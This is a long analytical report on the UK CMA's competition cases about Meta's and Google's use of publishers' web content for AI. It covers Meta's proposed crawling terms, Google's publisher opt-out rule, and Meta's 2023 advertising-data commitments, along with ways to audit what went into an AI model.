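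In 2019 the German competition authority objected that people could not use Facebook without letting Meta combine their data with information from other websites and apps. The European Court of Justice supported the authority's general approach in 2023. It also held that, under data protection law, users must be able to refuse data processing that the service does not need and still use the service. That rule protects people rather than companies, but publishers are asking for much the same right. Because the judgment came after Brexit, the CMA can consider it but does not have to follow it.

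The Facebook Marketplace case is closer to the present dispute because it was about business customers. Rival classified-advert services advertised on Facebook, and Meta's terms let it use the resulting data to help Marketplace. Value Added Resource's *EU Regulators Probe Facebook Marketplace Anti-Trust Concerns* quotes the Commission's preliminary view that these terms were "unjustified, disproportionate and not necessary" for display advertising. In November 2024 the Commission fined Meta about €798 million for abuses that included the terms, and Meta said it would appeal. The CMA's earlier case was similar, and Mondaq's *UK CMA secures commitments from Meta over its use of advertising data* describes it as a case about unfair trading terms.

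### What *Gormsen v Meta* adds

The Competition Appeal Tribunal is also dealing with a claim against Meta that Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a competition law academic, brought on behalf of more than 40 million UK users. Gormsen argues that Meta abused a dominant position by making people give up data about their activity elsewhere to use Facebook, and that it gave them too little in return.

In February 2023 the tribunal refused to let the claim go ahead because Gormsen had not shown a workable way to calculate what users had lost. It approved a revised version a year later, without deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong. The approval does show that the tribunal thought the argument worth a trial under British law.

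The early refusal also suggests that publishers would have difficulty putting a value on the permission Meta took. This would be easier for them than for Facebook's users, because AI companies pay for news archives and almost nobody pays an individual for a browsing history. A large publisher could cite its own licensing deals, but a local newspaper that has never sold a licence would have to argue from other companies' prices, and Meta would reply that no one had offered to buy the newspaper's archive.

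The CMA can find an abuse without calculating each publisher's loss. If it did find one, publishers could sue for compensation without proving the abuse themselves, because a final CMA infringement decision binds the courts. They would still have to prove how much they had lost.

### The publishers' case

Publishers say they depend on Meta to reach readers and that Meta gave them no way to refuse the clause while keeping their accounts. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026) reported critics' complaint that the update would have applied to every business client, even those that objected, without payment for the material.

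The lack of payment is not decisive, because Meta could argue that access to publishers' websites is a reasonable exchange for a free Page and a chance to reach millions of people. That argument is less convincing for a newspaper that already pays Meta for adverts. It also doesn't explain why Meta should get access to the whole website, regardless of how much the newspaper uses Facebook.

The case for unfairness depends more on the permission being unrelated to the service. To run a Facebook Page, Meta has to store and display what the publisher posts there. To show a link preview, it has to fetch the linked page and may need to check it for malicious software. None of this requires copying a newspaper's archive or using its articles to develop AI products for other businesses.

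Under the approach in *SABAM*, the CMA could accept the permissions that Meta needs to run its services and object to the rest, without having to condemn all crawling. Meta would find it hard to argue that Facebook needs the wider permission to work. Facebook Pages have operated since March 2024 under Commercial Terms with no crawling clause, which is probably the publishers' best evidence that the clause isn't necessary.

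### Meta's case

Stanciuc reported that Meta had told Reuters there were "no grounds" for an investigation. Meta has not published a full legal defence, but its statements and the case law suggest what it would argue.

Meta would probably first deny that it is dominant. Publishers can find readers through Google, YouTube, TikTok, newsletters and their own apps, and Facebook sends news sites far fewer visitors than it once did. This is a problem for publishers, because the less traffic Facebook sends them, the less they appear to need it. They could answer that they were unable to prevent the loss of traffic, and that the remaining readers are still too valuable to give up. The CMA would have to test that answer against each publisher's accounts.

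On fairness, Meta could argue that publishers had a choice, because they could keep their accounts and block its crawlers with robots.txt. This may be its most useful argument. If blocking works, a newspaper could have stayed on Facebook in November without letting Meta's training crawler into its archive, and the CMA would struggle to show that the terms caused much practical harm.

But some of Meta's crawlers may ignore robots.txt, and blocking them would not cancel the legal permission. The CMA could treat the resulting loss of legal protection as harm in itself. In October, Meta also failed to put its promise to respect robots.txt in the contract, which weakens the defence.

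Meta could also offer an objective justification, meaning a legitimate reason for conduct that would otherwise be an abuse. Its examples of product prices and advertising checks would be legitimate reasons to crawl a shop's catalogue or the page an advert leads to, but they don't explain why the same permission has to cover a newspaper's court reports.

The CMA seems likely to have more trouble proving dominance than unfairness. It can examine the wording of the terms now, but it will need new data to prove Meta's market power, and it has not yet defined the market.

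### Whether the pause makes the case moot

Meta also says it has promised not to change the terms without consulting publishers. Tameez reported that Meta had delayed the terms indefinitely by 5 November, so the CMA is partly investigating terms that have never taken effect.

The Competition Act lets the CMA open a Chapter II case when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a firm has already broken the prohibition. On 30 October the proposed terms did not bind any business. The CMA could argue that Meta's notice was itself an abuse, because Meta used it to tell businesses to accept the terms or leave, but it would be safer to rely on terms that Meta was already enforcing. That may be why the case page covers the existing terms, though the CMA has not said so.

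The pause does not end the case. The permission to crawl advertisers' websites is still in force, and the CMA can rule even on conduct that a company has stopped. Meta has said it will produce a new draft in early 2027. If the CMA closed the case now and then objected to that draft, it would have to repeat much of its work.

The pause makes the case less urgent and shifts attention to the advertising terms, which most of the October campaign overlooked. If the CMA found that those terms did not apply to publishers' articles in practice, or that Meta had never used them to collect any, it would have little left to investigate until the new draft appeared.

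### How the case could end

The CMA could close the investigation without a decision. It might find too little evidence of dominance, or accept that a new version of the terms had dealt with its concerns. It can also close a case to use its staff on other work. In August 2024 it dropped Competition Act investigations into Apple's and Google's app stores because it expected to deal with its concerns about them under the digital markets regime. It could do the same here if its board decided in spring 2027 to consider Meta for strategic market status (SMS). Publishers might get stronger rules that way, but they would have to wait longer.

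Meta could also offer commitments, which are binding promises. The CMA would consult other businesses on them and, if it accepted them, close the case without finding that Meta had broken the law. When it consulted on Meta's earlier commitments in 2023, the CMA said that accepting them would avoid a potentially lengthy investigation and bring changes sooner. Here, Meta could promise to let a business refuse any crawling that its accounts do not require without losing those accounts. It could also promise not to develop AI with articles it had collected under the advertising terms.

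Both sides might prefer this. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said it would work towards a "swift and satisfactory resolution", and Meta is rewriting the terms anyway. Meta also recently changed a different contract after talks with the regulator. In a statement on the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, on 24 November, the CMA (2026) reported that the company had made its terms fairer for consumers. Those talks concerned consumer law, and the CMA did not describe the changes, so they are only a limited guide to what Meta would accept here.

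A settlement would leave publishers without an infringement decision, so anyone who wanted compensation would have to prove in court, at great expense, that Meta was dominant and had abused its position. This might matter more to a newspaper that believes Meta has already used its archive than to one that mainly wants to keep Meta off its website.

If there is no settlement and the CMA still thinks Meta has probably broken the law, it can issue a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional case. Meta could then inspect the evidence and respond. This procedure is much like the EU one described in the European Commission's *Antitrust*, a press release on the Facebook Marketplace case. CMA officials other than those who issued the objections would then make the final decision on whether Meta had broken the law.

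If the CMA found an infringement, it could direct Meta to end the abuse, for example by removing the crawling permission or offering it separately. It could also fine Meta up to 10% of the group's worldwide turnover, or about $16.5 billion based on 2024 revenue. The actual fine would almost certainly be much smaller. The CMA starts with up to 30% of the company's turnover in the market concerned, depending on how serious the abuse was, then adjusts for the length of the abuse and other circumstances. If that market were display advertising and Meta still earned £4-5 billion a year from UK advertising, a 10% starting point would be £400-500 million.

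The CMA can fine Meta only for an abuse committed intentionally or negligently. A fine for the proposed terms alone seems unlikely because Meta withdrew them before they bound anyone. Meta could appeal against any infringement decision to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which can reconsider the evidence as well as the law. The CMA's earlier case against Meta took more than two years even though it ended in commitments, so a contested case and an appeal could easily last until the end of the decade.

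### The separate inquiry into Meta One

The CMA is keeping Meta One, the subscription service that worries the Federation of Small Businesses, outside the Competition Act case and has not decided whether to take formal action over it. Meta launched the Meta One packages for businesses in September. They offer AI tools and customised data about a business's audience, according to *Meta launches Meta One for Business add-on packages* (Hutchinson, 2026).

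Tobitt (2026), in *Facebook cash-for-links scheme excludes publishers (for now)*, explained that Meta was testing a limit of two free links a month on some Facebook pages. Businesses affected by the test could pay for more:

| Monthly price | Facebook links per month |
|---|---|
| Free | 2 |
| £11.29 | 2 |
| £37.65 | 8 |
| £112.98 | 20 |
| £376.60 | Unlimited |

A shop that wanted to post a link to its website every day would need the most expensive package, which costs about £4,500 a year. That price also covers other benefits. Meta is testing limits on Instagram too.

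According to Tobitt, news publishers are exempt for now, which is one reason the CMA can treat the two matters separately. But the test could still produce evidence for the main case. If many small firms pay for something that used to be free, and few move to another platform, that would suggest businesses have no good substitute for access to Meta's audiences. If most leave or post fewer links, Meta could cite that to argue that it isn't dominant.

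## Google search: publisher controls under strategic market status

While the CMA gathers evidence about Meta, it already has a rule in force on how Google may use publishers' articles in AI. It was able to make that rule because it has designated Google, but not Meta, as having strategic market status. The maximum fine for breaking the rule is the same as under the Competition Act.

### From designation to rule

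The CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search on 10 October 2025, after finding that the company had "substantial and entrenched market power". It proposed the publisher rules on 28 January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June. The rules were the first conduct requirement the CMA had imposed on any company. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that publishers had too little choice over whether Google used their articles in AI and too little information about how it did so, and that Google did not credit them effectively.

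In March, before the CMA's decision was final, Google said it was developing a way for websites to opt out of AI features in search. It began testing an opt-out with some UK site owners on the day the CMA imposed the rule.

The binding text is the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. It defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so it protects shops and bloggers as well as newspapers, wherever they are based. But it covers only AI output that Google shows to people in the UK. Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026. The rule lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

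### What one newspaper can refuse

Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects a newspaper's pages for the search engine, and Google can also use those copies for AI. It can train models on them, which includes fine-tuning, or further training for a particular job. It can also use them for grounding, which means consulting pages to write or check an answer. AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results, and AI Mode, a conversational version of search, both use grounding.

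| Use of the newspaper's pages | Can the newspaper refuse? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | Yes, but it loses its search traffic | Blocking Googlebot |
| Grounding AI answers in search | Yes, for all of Google's AI search features together | A setting in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners |
| Training the models behind those features | Yes, for material Google has not yet used | Google-Extended |
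| Training and grounding Google's other AI products, such as the Gemini assistant | Yes, but only both together | Google-Extended |

Google-Extended is a name that a publisher can list in its robots.txt file. If a publisher does so, Googlebot still visits the site, but Google should not use what it collects for the purposes in the last two rows.

A newspaper that refuses all the AI uses keeps its place in ordinary search. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain that Google must not introduce ranking signals meant to demote such a newspaper, or remove the snippets under its links. However, the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect on ranking. A ban that depends on Google's purpose is also hard to check from outside. If a newspaper's traffic fell after it opted out, its editor could not easily tell whether Google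 had punished it or made a routine change to the algorithm.

A companion rule on fair ranking should help a little. According to the PPA, the trade body for magazine publishers, the rule also bars Google from penalising publishers that opt out of AI training. Google must give 30 business days' notice of major ranking changes if publishers could act to reduce the impact.

The newspaper cannot make Google remove articles that Google has already added to its models. It also cannot stop Google from using copies in open-source datasets whose makers obtained them legally, though Google may not knowingly pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out. The newspaper cannot charge Google under the rule, and although it can offer to sell a licence, Google does not have to buy one.

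For now the newspaper also has limited control over individual articles. The rule requires Google to let publishers opt out by directory (a section of a site, such as `/investigations/`) and, from 3 March 2027, by page. Google's setting applies to a whole Search Console "property", but owners can register a single directory as a property, which may be how Google intends to meet the directory requirement.

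### Attribution and traffic figures

If the newspaper stays in, Google must take reasonable steps to attribute its content clearly and accurately in AI answers, and give readers a clear way to reach the original. Many publishers wanted a stricter duty, such as "prominent" attribution. Google replied that it already had strong reasons to credit its sources, and that a badly drafted rule could force it to list dozens of irrelevant ones. The CMA dropped a draft reference to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, because it accepted that such sources are hard to identify. It also decided against a special complaints process for wrong attributions, which it thought too burdensome for an index of billions of websites.

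Google must also tell publishers how often their content appears in its AI search features, how many people click through, and the resulting click-through rate. The CMA expects Google to label those clicks so that publishers can recognise these visitors on their own sites. A newspaper could then check whether people who arrive from an AI answer read a second article or subscribe.

### Publishers' objections

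Google includes every site in its AI search features unless the owner objects. Several respondents to the CMA's consultation, including MOW and the Daily Mail's owner, DMG Media, wanted Google to ask permission first. The CMA answered that its rule dealt with Google's position in search, while the government was still working on copyright. Google had warned against tighter restrictions than its AI rivals face, which an opt-in rule for Google alone would have imposed.

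Publishers also wanted separate controls for each feature so that they could, for example, accept AI Overviews, which are hard to avoid at the top of the page, and refuse AI Mode. Google told the CMA that search is one integrated product and that people move between the two features. The CMA thought separate controls could work but might make the choice too complicated, and it had seen no evidence that they were necessary. Eilidh Wilson of the PPA was still objecting to the single setting in November, as Abu-Fadel reported in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (2026).

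The CMA did give way on fine-tuning, which its January proposal had left out of the controls for AI search. Press Gazette's *UK publishers urge CMA to curb Google in UK* quotes DMG's argument that Google could get round the opt-out by fine-tuning its models so often that it barely needed grounding. Google said a control over fine-tuning could make it worse at judging which pages were relevant. It later accepted that it could keep opted-out material out of fine-tuning, and the CMA added this to the rule.

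Many publishers would have preferred Google to use one crawler for search and another for AI. They could then have blocked the AI crawler and tracked its visits in their server records, instead of trusting Google to sort the material after collecting it. Google called this an extreme remedy that would disrupt search. The CMA concluded that separate crawlers would be about as effective as the controls but cost more, since even a small extra load on each site adds up across the web. It added that someone would still have to check what Google did with the pages internally.

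The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' bargaining position, because Google might pay for articles it could otherwise lose. The most serious objection is that Google rarely depends on one newspaper. Suppose three papers report a rise in council tax and one of them opts out. Google can still write its summary from the other two, and the paper that opted out will appear only in the ordinary links below. The CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary* records a participant making this point about substitution. The opt-out therefore gives the most bargaining power to publishers with material that nobody else has, or to a large group that opts out together.

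The CMA had planned to wait 12 months after imposing the rule before deciding whether to do more about payment. In its final decision, it said it would bring that work forward "if needed". By then Google had announced a further expansion of AI in search.

Google may also be able to pay publishers not to use the control. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google* (Tobitt, 2026) relayed a report that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. The rule bans Google from penalising publishers for opting out, but the CMA's notes allow it to negotiate agreements about their use of the controls. Offering publishers money to stay in is probably lawful, but threatening to withdraw money is closer to a penalty. The CMA's examples of penalties, however, all concern ordinary search results.

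### How far Google had complied

Google made the opt-out setting available worldwide on 31 August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026). Google also showed site owners how often their pages appeared in AI features, but not how often people clicked on them. Publishers therefore had the opt-out for three months without knowing how much traffic they would lose by using it.

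Most of those Abu-Fadel quoted in November had decided to wait. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off". *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out as a test and estimated that Google's AI features had supplied 21% of its clicks. The site may also have gained clicks on its ordinary listings. A single site is a poor guide to what a newspaper would experience, but a potential loss of 21% of clicks helps explain why publishers are waiting.

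Google began adding click figures on 1 December, two days before the deadline. It said half of the sites appearing daily in its AI search features had a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, did not find a higher rate on most of the websites he checked, though he cautioned that they were not a fair sample.

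The new figures also cannot show how many readers publishers have lost to AI answers. A newspaper that appears in 500,000 AI answers in a month and receives 5,000 clicks from them knows it would lose those clicks by opting out, but not how many of the other readers would have clicked an ordinary link if Google had shown no summary. Opting out would not recover all of those readers, because Google could still show a summary based on other sites.

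By early December, Google had provided the main opt-out and the basic figures but still had to give publishers the page-level control. The CMA does not appear to have said publicly whether Google has complied. During the first year, Google must report to the CMA every six months, including on how many publishers use each control.

### How Google's position compares with Meta's

Publishers depend on Google for search traffic. The European Publishers Council told the CMA that blocking Googlebot "is not commercially viable for most publishers". A newspaper that blocked it would lose readers who were already looking for its stories, and no other search engine could send it nearly as many. MOW could at least present giving up Meta's social media and advertising accounts as a realistic choice for publishers, but nobody ran a similar campaign for newspapers to leave Google search.

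Google crawls publishers' sites by default, without a signed agreement. Some respondents told the CMA that by admitting Googlebot they had agreed only to appear in search results, and a publisher can still make that argument in a copyright case. Meta's proposed terms contained an express permission, which would have made the argument much harder.

Publishers are in a better technical position with Meta than with Google, because Meta has a separate training crawler, which is roughly what they asked Google for and did not get. A setting like Google's would therefore add little with Meta, where publishers' main problem is the contract.

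A similar rule for Meta would have to let a business refuse crawling and AI use of its website without losing its accounts, even if Meta's terms said otherwise. The refusal would need to cover the whole site, even when other people share its links, and apply to contractors as well as Meta's own crawlers. The rule could still allow crawling for link previews and advert checks, but forbid Meta from reusing the results for AI. The ban on penalties would have to cover how widely Meta shows a publisher's posts and how it treats the publisher's adverts, since Meta has no comparable search ranking to manipulate.

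The CMA would also have to decide what to do about articles and videos that publishers post on Facebook itself. The Google rule covers only content that Google collects by crawling the open web, so it offers little guidance on this.

Google's Gemini assistant is outside the company's search designation, but the publisher rule still covers Gemini's use of pages that Google collected for search. If the CMA designated Meta only for social media, it could try the same approach with pages that Meta collected under the terms for using Facebook. It could restrict their use in other Meta products, such as its AI assistant, without designating those products.

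## Meta's advertising data: an earlier Competition Act case

The CMA cannot yet write a rule for Meta like the one it wrote for Google, but it has already completed one Competition Act case against Meta. Case AT.51013, opened in June 2021, was about the data Meta collects from businesses that advertise with it. The CMA closed the case in November 2023 after Meta made binding promises, which are still in force, about how it would use the data.

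### Using advertisers' data to compete with them

Meta launched Facebook Marketplace, its classified adverts service, in the UK in October 2016, and by 2020 it had 20-30 million monthly users there, according to the CMA's *Decision to accept binding commitments offered by Meta* (2023). Marketplace's competitors include eBay, Gumtree and Etsy. Companies like these also buy adverts on Facebook and Instagram.

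Meta learns a lot about its rivals' shoppers from those adverts. If someone clicks on a rival's Facebook advert for trainers, Meta records the click. If the rival has installed Pixel, a piece of Meta's code that tracks visits to an advertiser's website, Meta may also learn whether that person bought the trainers. It could then show the same person trainers for sale on Marketplace, an example the CMA used when it announced the settlement. The rival would have paid Meta for an advert that helped Meta win the sale.

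The CMA had two concerns about conduct that it suspected had begun by January 2015. One was that Meta's standard terms let it use advertisers' data to develop almost any product. Most advertisers had "little choice in practice" but to accept the terms, which allowed more use of their data than Meta needed to provide advertising. The CMA therefore suspected an unfair trading condition, as it does in the investigation it opened in October 2026.

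The CMA's other concern was that Meta had used competitors' advertising data in Marketplace. It had evidence of this, and suspected that the data had helped Meta plan, launch and run the service. The CMA has not yet said whether it has similar evidence about publishers' articles.

Meta had about half of UK display advertising and the next largest supplier had 5-10%, which supported the CMA's suspicion that Meta was dominant.

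### Why the case took 29 months

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2021 | The CMA opens the investigation |
| July 2022 | The CMA decides to continue after its initial evidence-gathering |
| 19 May 2023 | Meta formally offers commitments |
| 26 May to 26 June 2023 | The CMA consults on them |
| 3 November 2023 | The CMA accepts the commitments and closes the case |
| 20 August 2024 | The CMA accepts a variation |

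The CMA spent most of the case gathering and analysing evidence. Its case page, *Investigation into Meta's (formerly Facebook) use of data*, records two extensions. The first stage was due to end in February 2022 but lasted until that summer, and the CMA later moved the end of its analysis from autumn 2022 to summer 2023. It had also narrowed the case by pausing its work on Facebook Dating and on some data from Facebook Login, which lets people sign in to other websites with their Facebook account.

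The CMA consulted on Meta's proposed commitments and accepted them less than six months after the formal offer. Nine classified-advertising companies and a dating app responded to the consultation. Three doubted that the commitments would fully work, but Meta made only one small change, to clarify what counted as an advertiser's consent.

At the same pace, the current case would reach a settlement at the end of March 2029. It could well be quicker, because the disputed contract is public and Meta is already rewriting it. But the CMA cannot make a company offer commitments, so the timing depends largely on when Meta decides to settle.

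The CMA closed the case without deciding whether Meta was dominant or had abused its position, and Meta maintained that it had done nothing wrong. The European Commission had opened its own case at the same time as the CMA. It was also examining whether Meta gave Marketplace an unfair advantage by building it into Facebook, according to *CMA and EU open investigations into Facebook’s use of ad data*, a report from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Two respondents wanted the CMA to address this too, but it said the issue was outside its case. The Commission fined Meta in November 2024, a year after the CMA had secured its changes.

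### What Meta promised

Meta's strictest promises concerned Marketplace. A business that considered itself a competitor could opt out of Meta's use of its advertising data there. The CMA's *Consolidated text of the Original Commitments as varied* also lists 29 companies that Meta would opt out automatically unless they objected, including eBay, Vinted and Rightmove. Axel Springer and Schibsted are on the list too. They are better known as news publishers but have had large classified-advertising businesses.

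A company that opted out could no longer advertise on Marketplace, though it could still advertise elsewhere on Facebook and on Instagram. The CMA accepted this because these competitors typically spent a minimal part of their Meta advertising money on Marketplace.

Meta had to keep the data out of Marketplace in two ways:

1. **Choosing listings.** Marketplace uses machine-learning models to decide which items to show each person. Meta had to remove opted-out advertisers' data from the systems behind those decisions, and from any other system that fed directly into them. It also had to retrain any model that had already used the data.
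2. **Improving the service.** Meta's staff search its databases for ways to improve Marketplace. Meta planned to make them explain why they wanted the data and confirm that they would exclude anything identifying an opted-out advertiser. Its systems would block searches that did not meet the conditions.

Meta made a weaker promise about other products, agreeing to use "all reasonable endeavours" to stop staff from using data that identified an advertiser to develop a product that competed with that advertiser. It added a sentence to this effect to its code of conduct, with an exception for uses that its lawyers had approved in advance, and agreed to train the relevant staff every year.

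One respondent wanted technical controls for Meta's other shopping services too. The CMA refused because it had found evidence of actual use only in Marketplace. If the CMA finds that Meta's terms allow it to use publishers' articles but has no evidence that Meta has done so, the CMA might again accept a promise about staff conduct instead of technical controls. Publishers with records of Meta's crawlers visiting their sites therefore have good reason to send them to the CMA now.

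Meta did not offer to change its standard terms, saying that they applied worldwide. The critic who doubted Meta's ability to trace its data also objected that the CMA would be relying on Meta's goodwill while the terms still permitted the conduct. The CMA replied that its decision was public, so advertisers would know that Meta had to behave differently in the UK.

Meta made one late change, which limited the effect of those terms. It agreed that a competitor that accepted them would not be treated as explicitly consenting to the use of its identifiable data in product development. In October 2026, publishers wanted much the same principle applied to their websites.

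### How the CMA monitors Meta

In December 2023 the CMA approved the accountancy firm Grant Thornton as monitoring trustee, an independent body that checks whether a company is keeping its commitments. Meta pays the trustee, but the CMA can instruct it. The trustee has a technical expert and can inspect Meta's algorithms, databases and internal tools where its work requires this. It reported to the CMA every three months at first and now reports every six months.

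Meta must tell the CMA about a possible breach within five working days of becoming aware of it, although it can first take up to 14 days to assess what it has found. If the CMA reasonably suspects a breach, it can reopen the investigation. It can also ask a court to make Meta comply.

Advertisers get no right to inspect Meta's systems. One respondent asked for that right in 2023 and a respondent raised it again in 2024, but the CMA thought the trustee was enough. A trustee can see more than an advertiser could learn from its own account. But the CMA's case page contains none of the trustee's reports, so outsiders have little evidence of how well the controls work.

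### The 2024 variation

In April 2024 Meta asked for another way to meet its Marketplace commitments. It could remove every advertiser's data, rather than only the data of competitors that had opted out. The CMA's *Notice of intention to vary the commitments offered by Meta* (2024) explained that this would make the opt-out redundant and that all advertisers could continue to advertise on Marketplace.

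The CMA could accept the change only if the revised commitments still dealt with its concerns. It received one response and approved the variation on 20 August. The CMA (2024) said in its announcement that Meta planned to use the wider option. According to the *Decision to accept a variation of commitments offered by Meta* (2024), Meta can switch back to the opt-out system but must give at least a month's notice and agree with the CMA when it will tell advertisers.

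The CMA did not explain why Meta wanted the change. Meta may have found it easier to exclude everyone's data than to sort it by advertiser. It would probably be less willing to exclude every publisher's articles from its AI models, because they are useful training material.

The CMA lists no later change to Meta's commitments or release from them. The promise about product development runs until about May 2029 and the Marketplace controls until about November 2029, unless Meta closes Marketplace in the UK first. The CMA could also replace either with new rules if it gave Meta strategic market status.

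These commitments give publishers only limited protection. If a newspaper uses Pixel to measure its subscription adverts, the commitments cover the information that Pixel sends to Meta about the newspaper's readers. They probably do not cover articles that Meta's crawlers copy from the newspaper's site, because the newspaper has not shared those articles for advertising purposes. The sentence in Meta's code of conduct also applies only to "non-public" information, which would exclude most journalism.

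### Adapting the commitments to publishers' articles

A promise that restricted only Meta's conduct would suit publishers less well than it suited eBay, because publishers object to the permission in Meta's contract and need the contract changed. The CMA has accepted commitments about a company's future contracts before, in a case about vehicle servicing. When a respondent cited that case in 2023, the CMA replied that commitments depend on the individual case, so it is free to ask for more this time.

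The CMA would also have to rewrite the exceptions. The 2023 commitments allow Meta to use the restricted data to develop its advertising service, which made sense because advertisers had supplied the data for that purpose. If the same exception applied to articles, Meta could use them in AI tools for advertisers, one of the main uses it kept when it revised the proposed terms on 16 October.

The 2023 promise about product development applies only where Meta's product competes with the advertiser's. Under a similar promise, a publisher would have to show that an AI assistant competes with a newspaper, and Meta could dispute this for every new feature. A right to refuse that did not depend on competition would avoid this dispute.

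Treating the UK separately would also be harder with an AI model. Meta can use different data to choose Marketplace listings for British users, but developers usually train a large AI model once and use it in many countries. To keep British articles out of its UK products, Meta would have to leave them out of the model it uses everywhere or run a separate model for the UK.

### Checking what went into an AI model

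Under its guidance, the CMA will not accept commitments if it would be difficult to tell whether the company was complying with them. In 2023 it was satisfied that a trustee could check whether Meta was complying.

The trustee could do much the same for crawling. Meta attaches an account number or other identifier to an advertiser's data, and a crawled page can be identified by its web address. Meta could keep a list of excluded sites, and the trustee could compare it with the crawlers' records. Newspapers could help because their servers record visits from any crawler that identifies itself, though those records don't show what Meta did with the pages afterwards.

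Copies are harder to control. Other websites republish articles, readers paste them into Facebook posts, and AI developers use datasets that other people have compiled. A filter that looks for the newspaper's web address would miss all these copies.

In 2023, a respondent raised a similar problem. Citing an internal Facebook document that had become public, the respondent doubted that Meta could always tell where its data came from and wanted Meta to improve this. The CMA replied that Meta's staff could look up a particular competitor only if the data identified it. That is a reasonable answer for an analyst studying eBay's adverts, but it doesn't work for AI training, because a model can learn from an article even if nobody at Meta knows which newspaper published it.

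Testing the finished model is not a reliable substitute. A model that can reproduce a long passage from an article was probably trained on that text, though perhaps from a copy on another site. Failure to reproduce a passage proves little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. Statistical tests look for text that a model predicts unusually well, but Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that such tests mostly did little better than guessing on the language models they studied.

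Publishers could also hide invented sentences in their pages and later test whether a model had been trained on them. Researchers at Imperial College London tried this in 2024 with a fairly small model. They could detect long sentences that appeared a thousand times in the training data, but not shorter ones that appeared a hundred times. A newspaper with a large archive might be able to repeat a sentence a thousand times, but Meta could remove obvious duplicates before training.

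The trustee would therefore need to check the dataset before training began. It could search the dataset for a sample of articles, including copies from other sites, and confirm that Meta had used the same dataset for the model it released. The 2023 commitments give the trustee broad enough access for these checks, but the CMA would have to write the duty to carry them out into any new commitments.

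If the trustee found a newspaper's articles in a model, the CMA could point out that Meta has already agreed to retrain models in Marketplace. Retraining a large general-purpose model would cost far more, so Meta would be more likely to agree to leave the articles out of the next model than to retrain the current one. For models Meta has already trained, the trustee would have to rely on whatever records Meta had kept.
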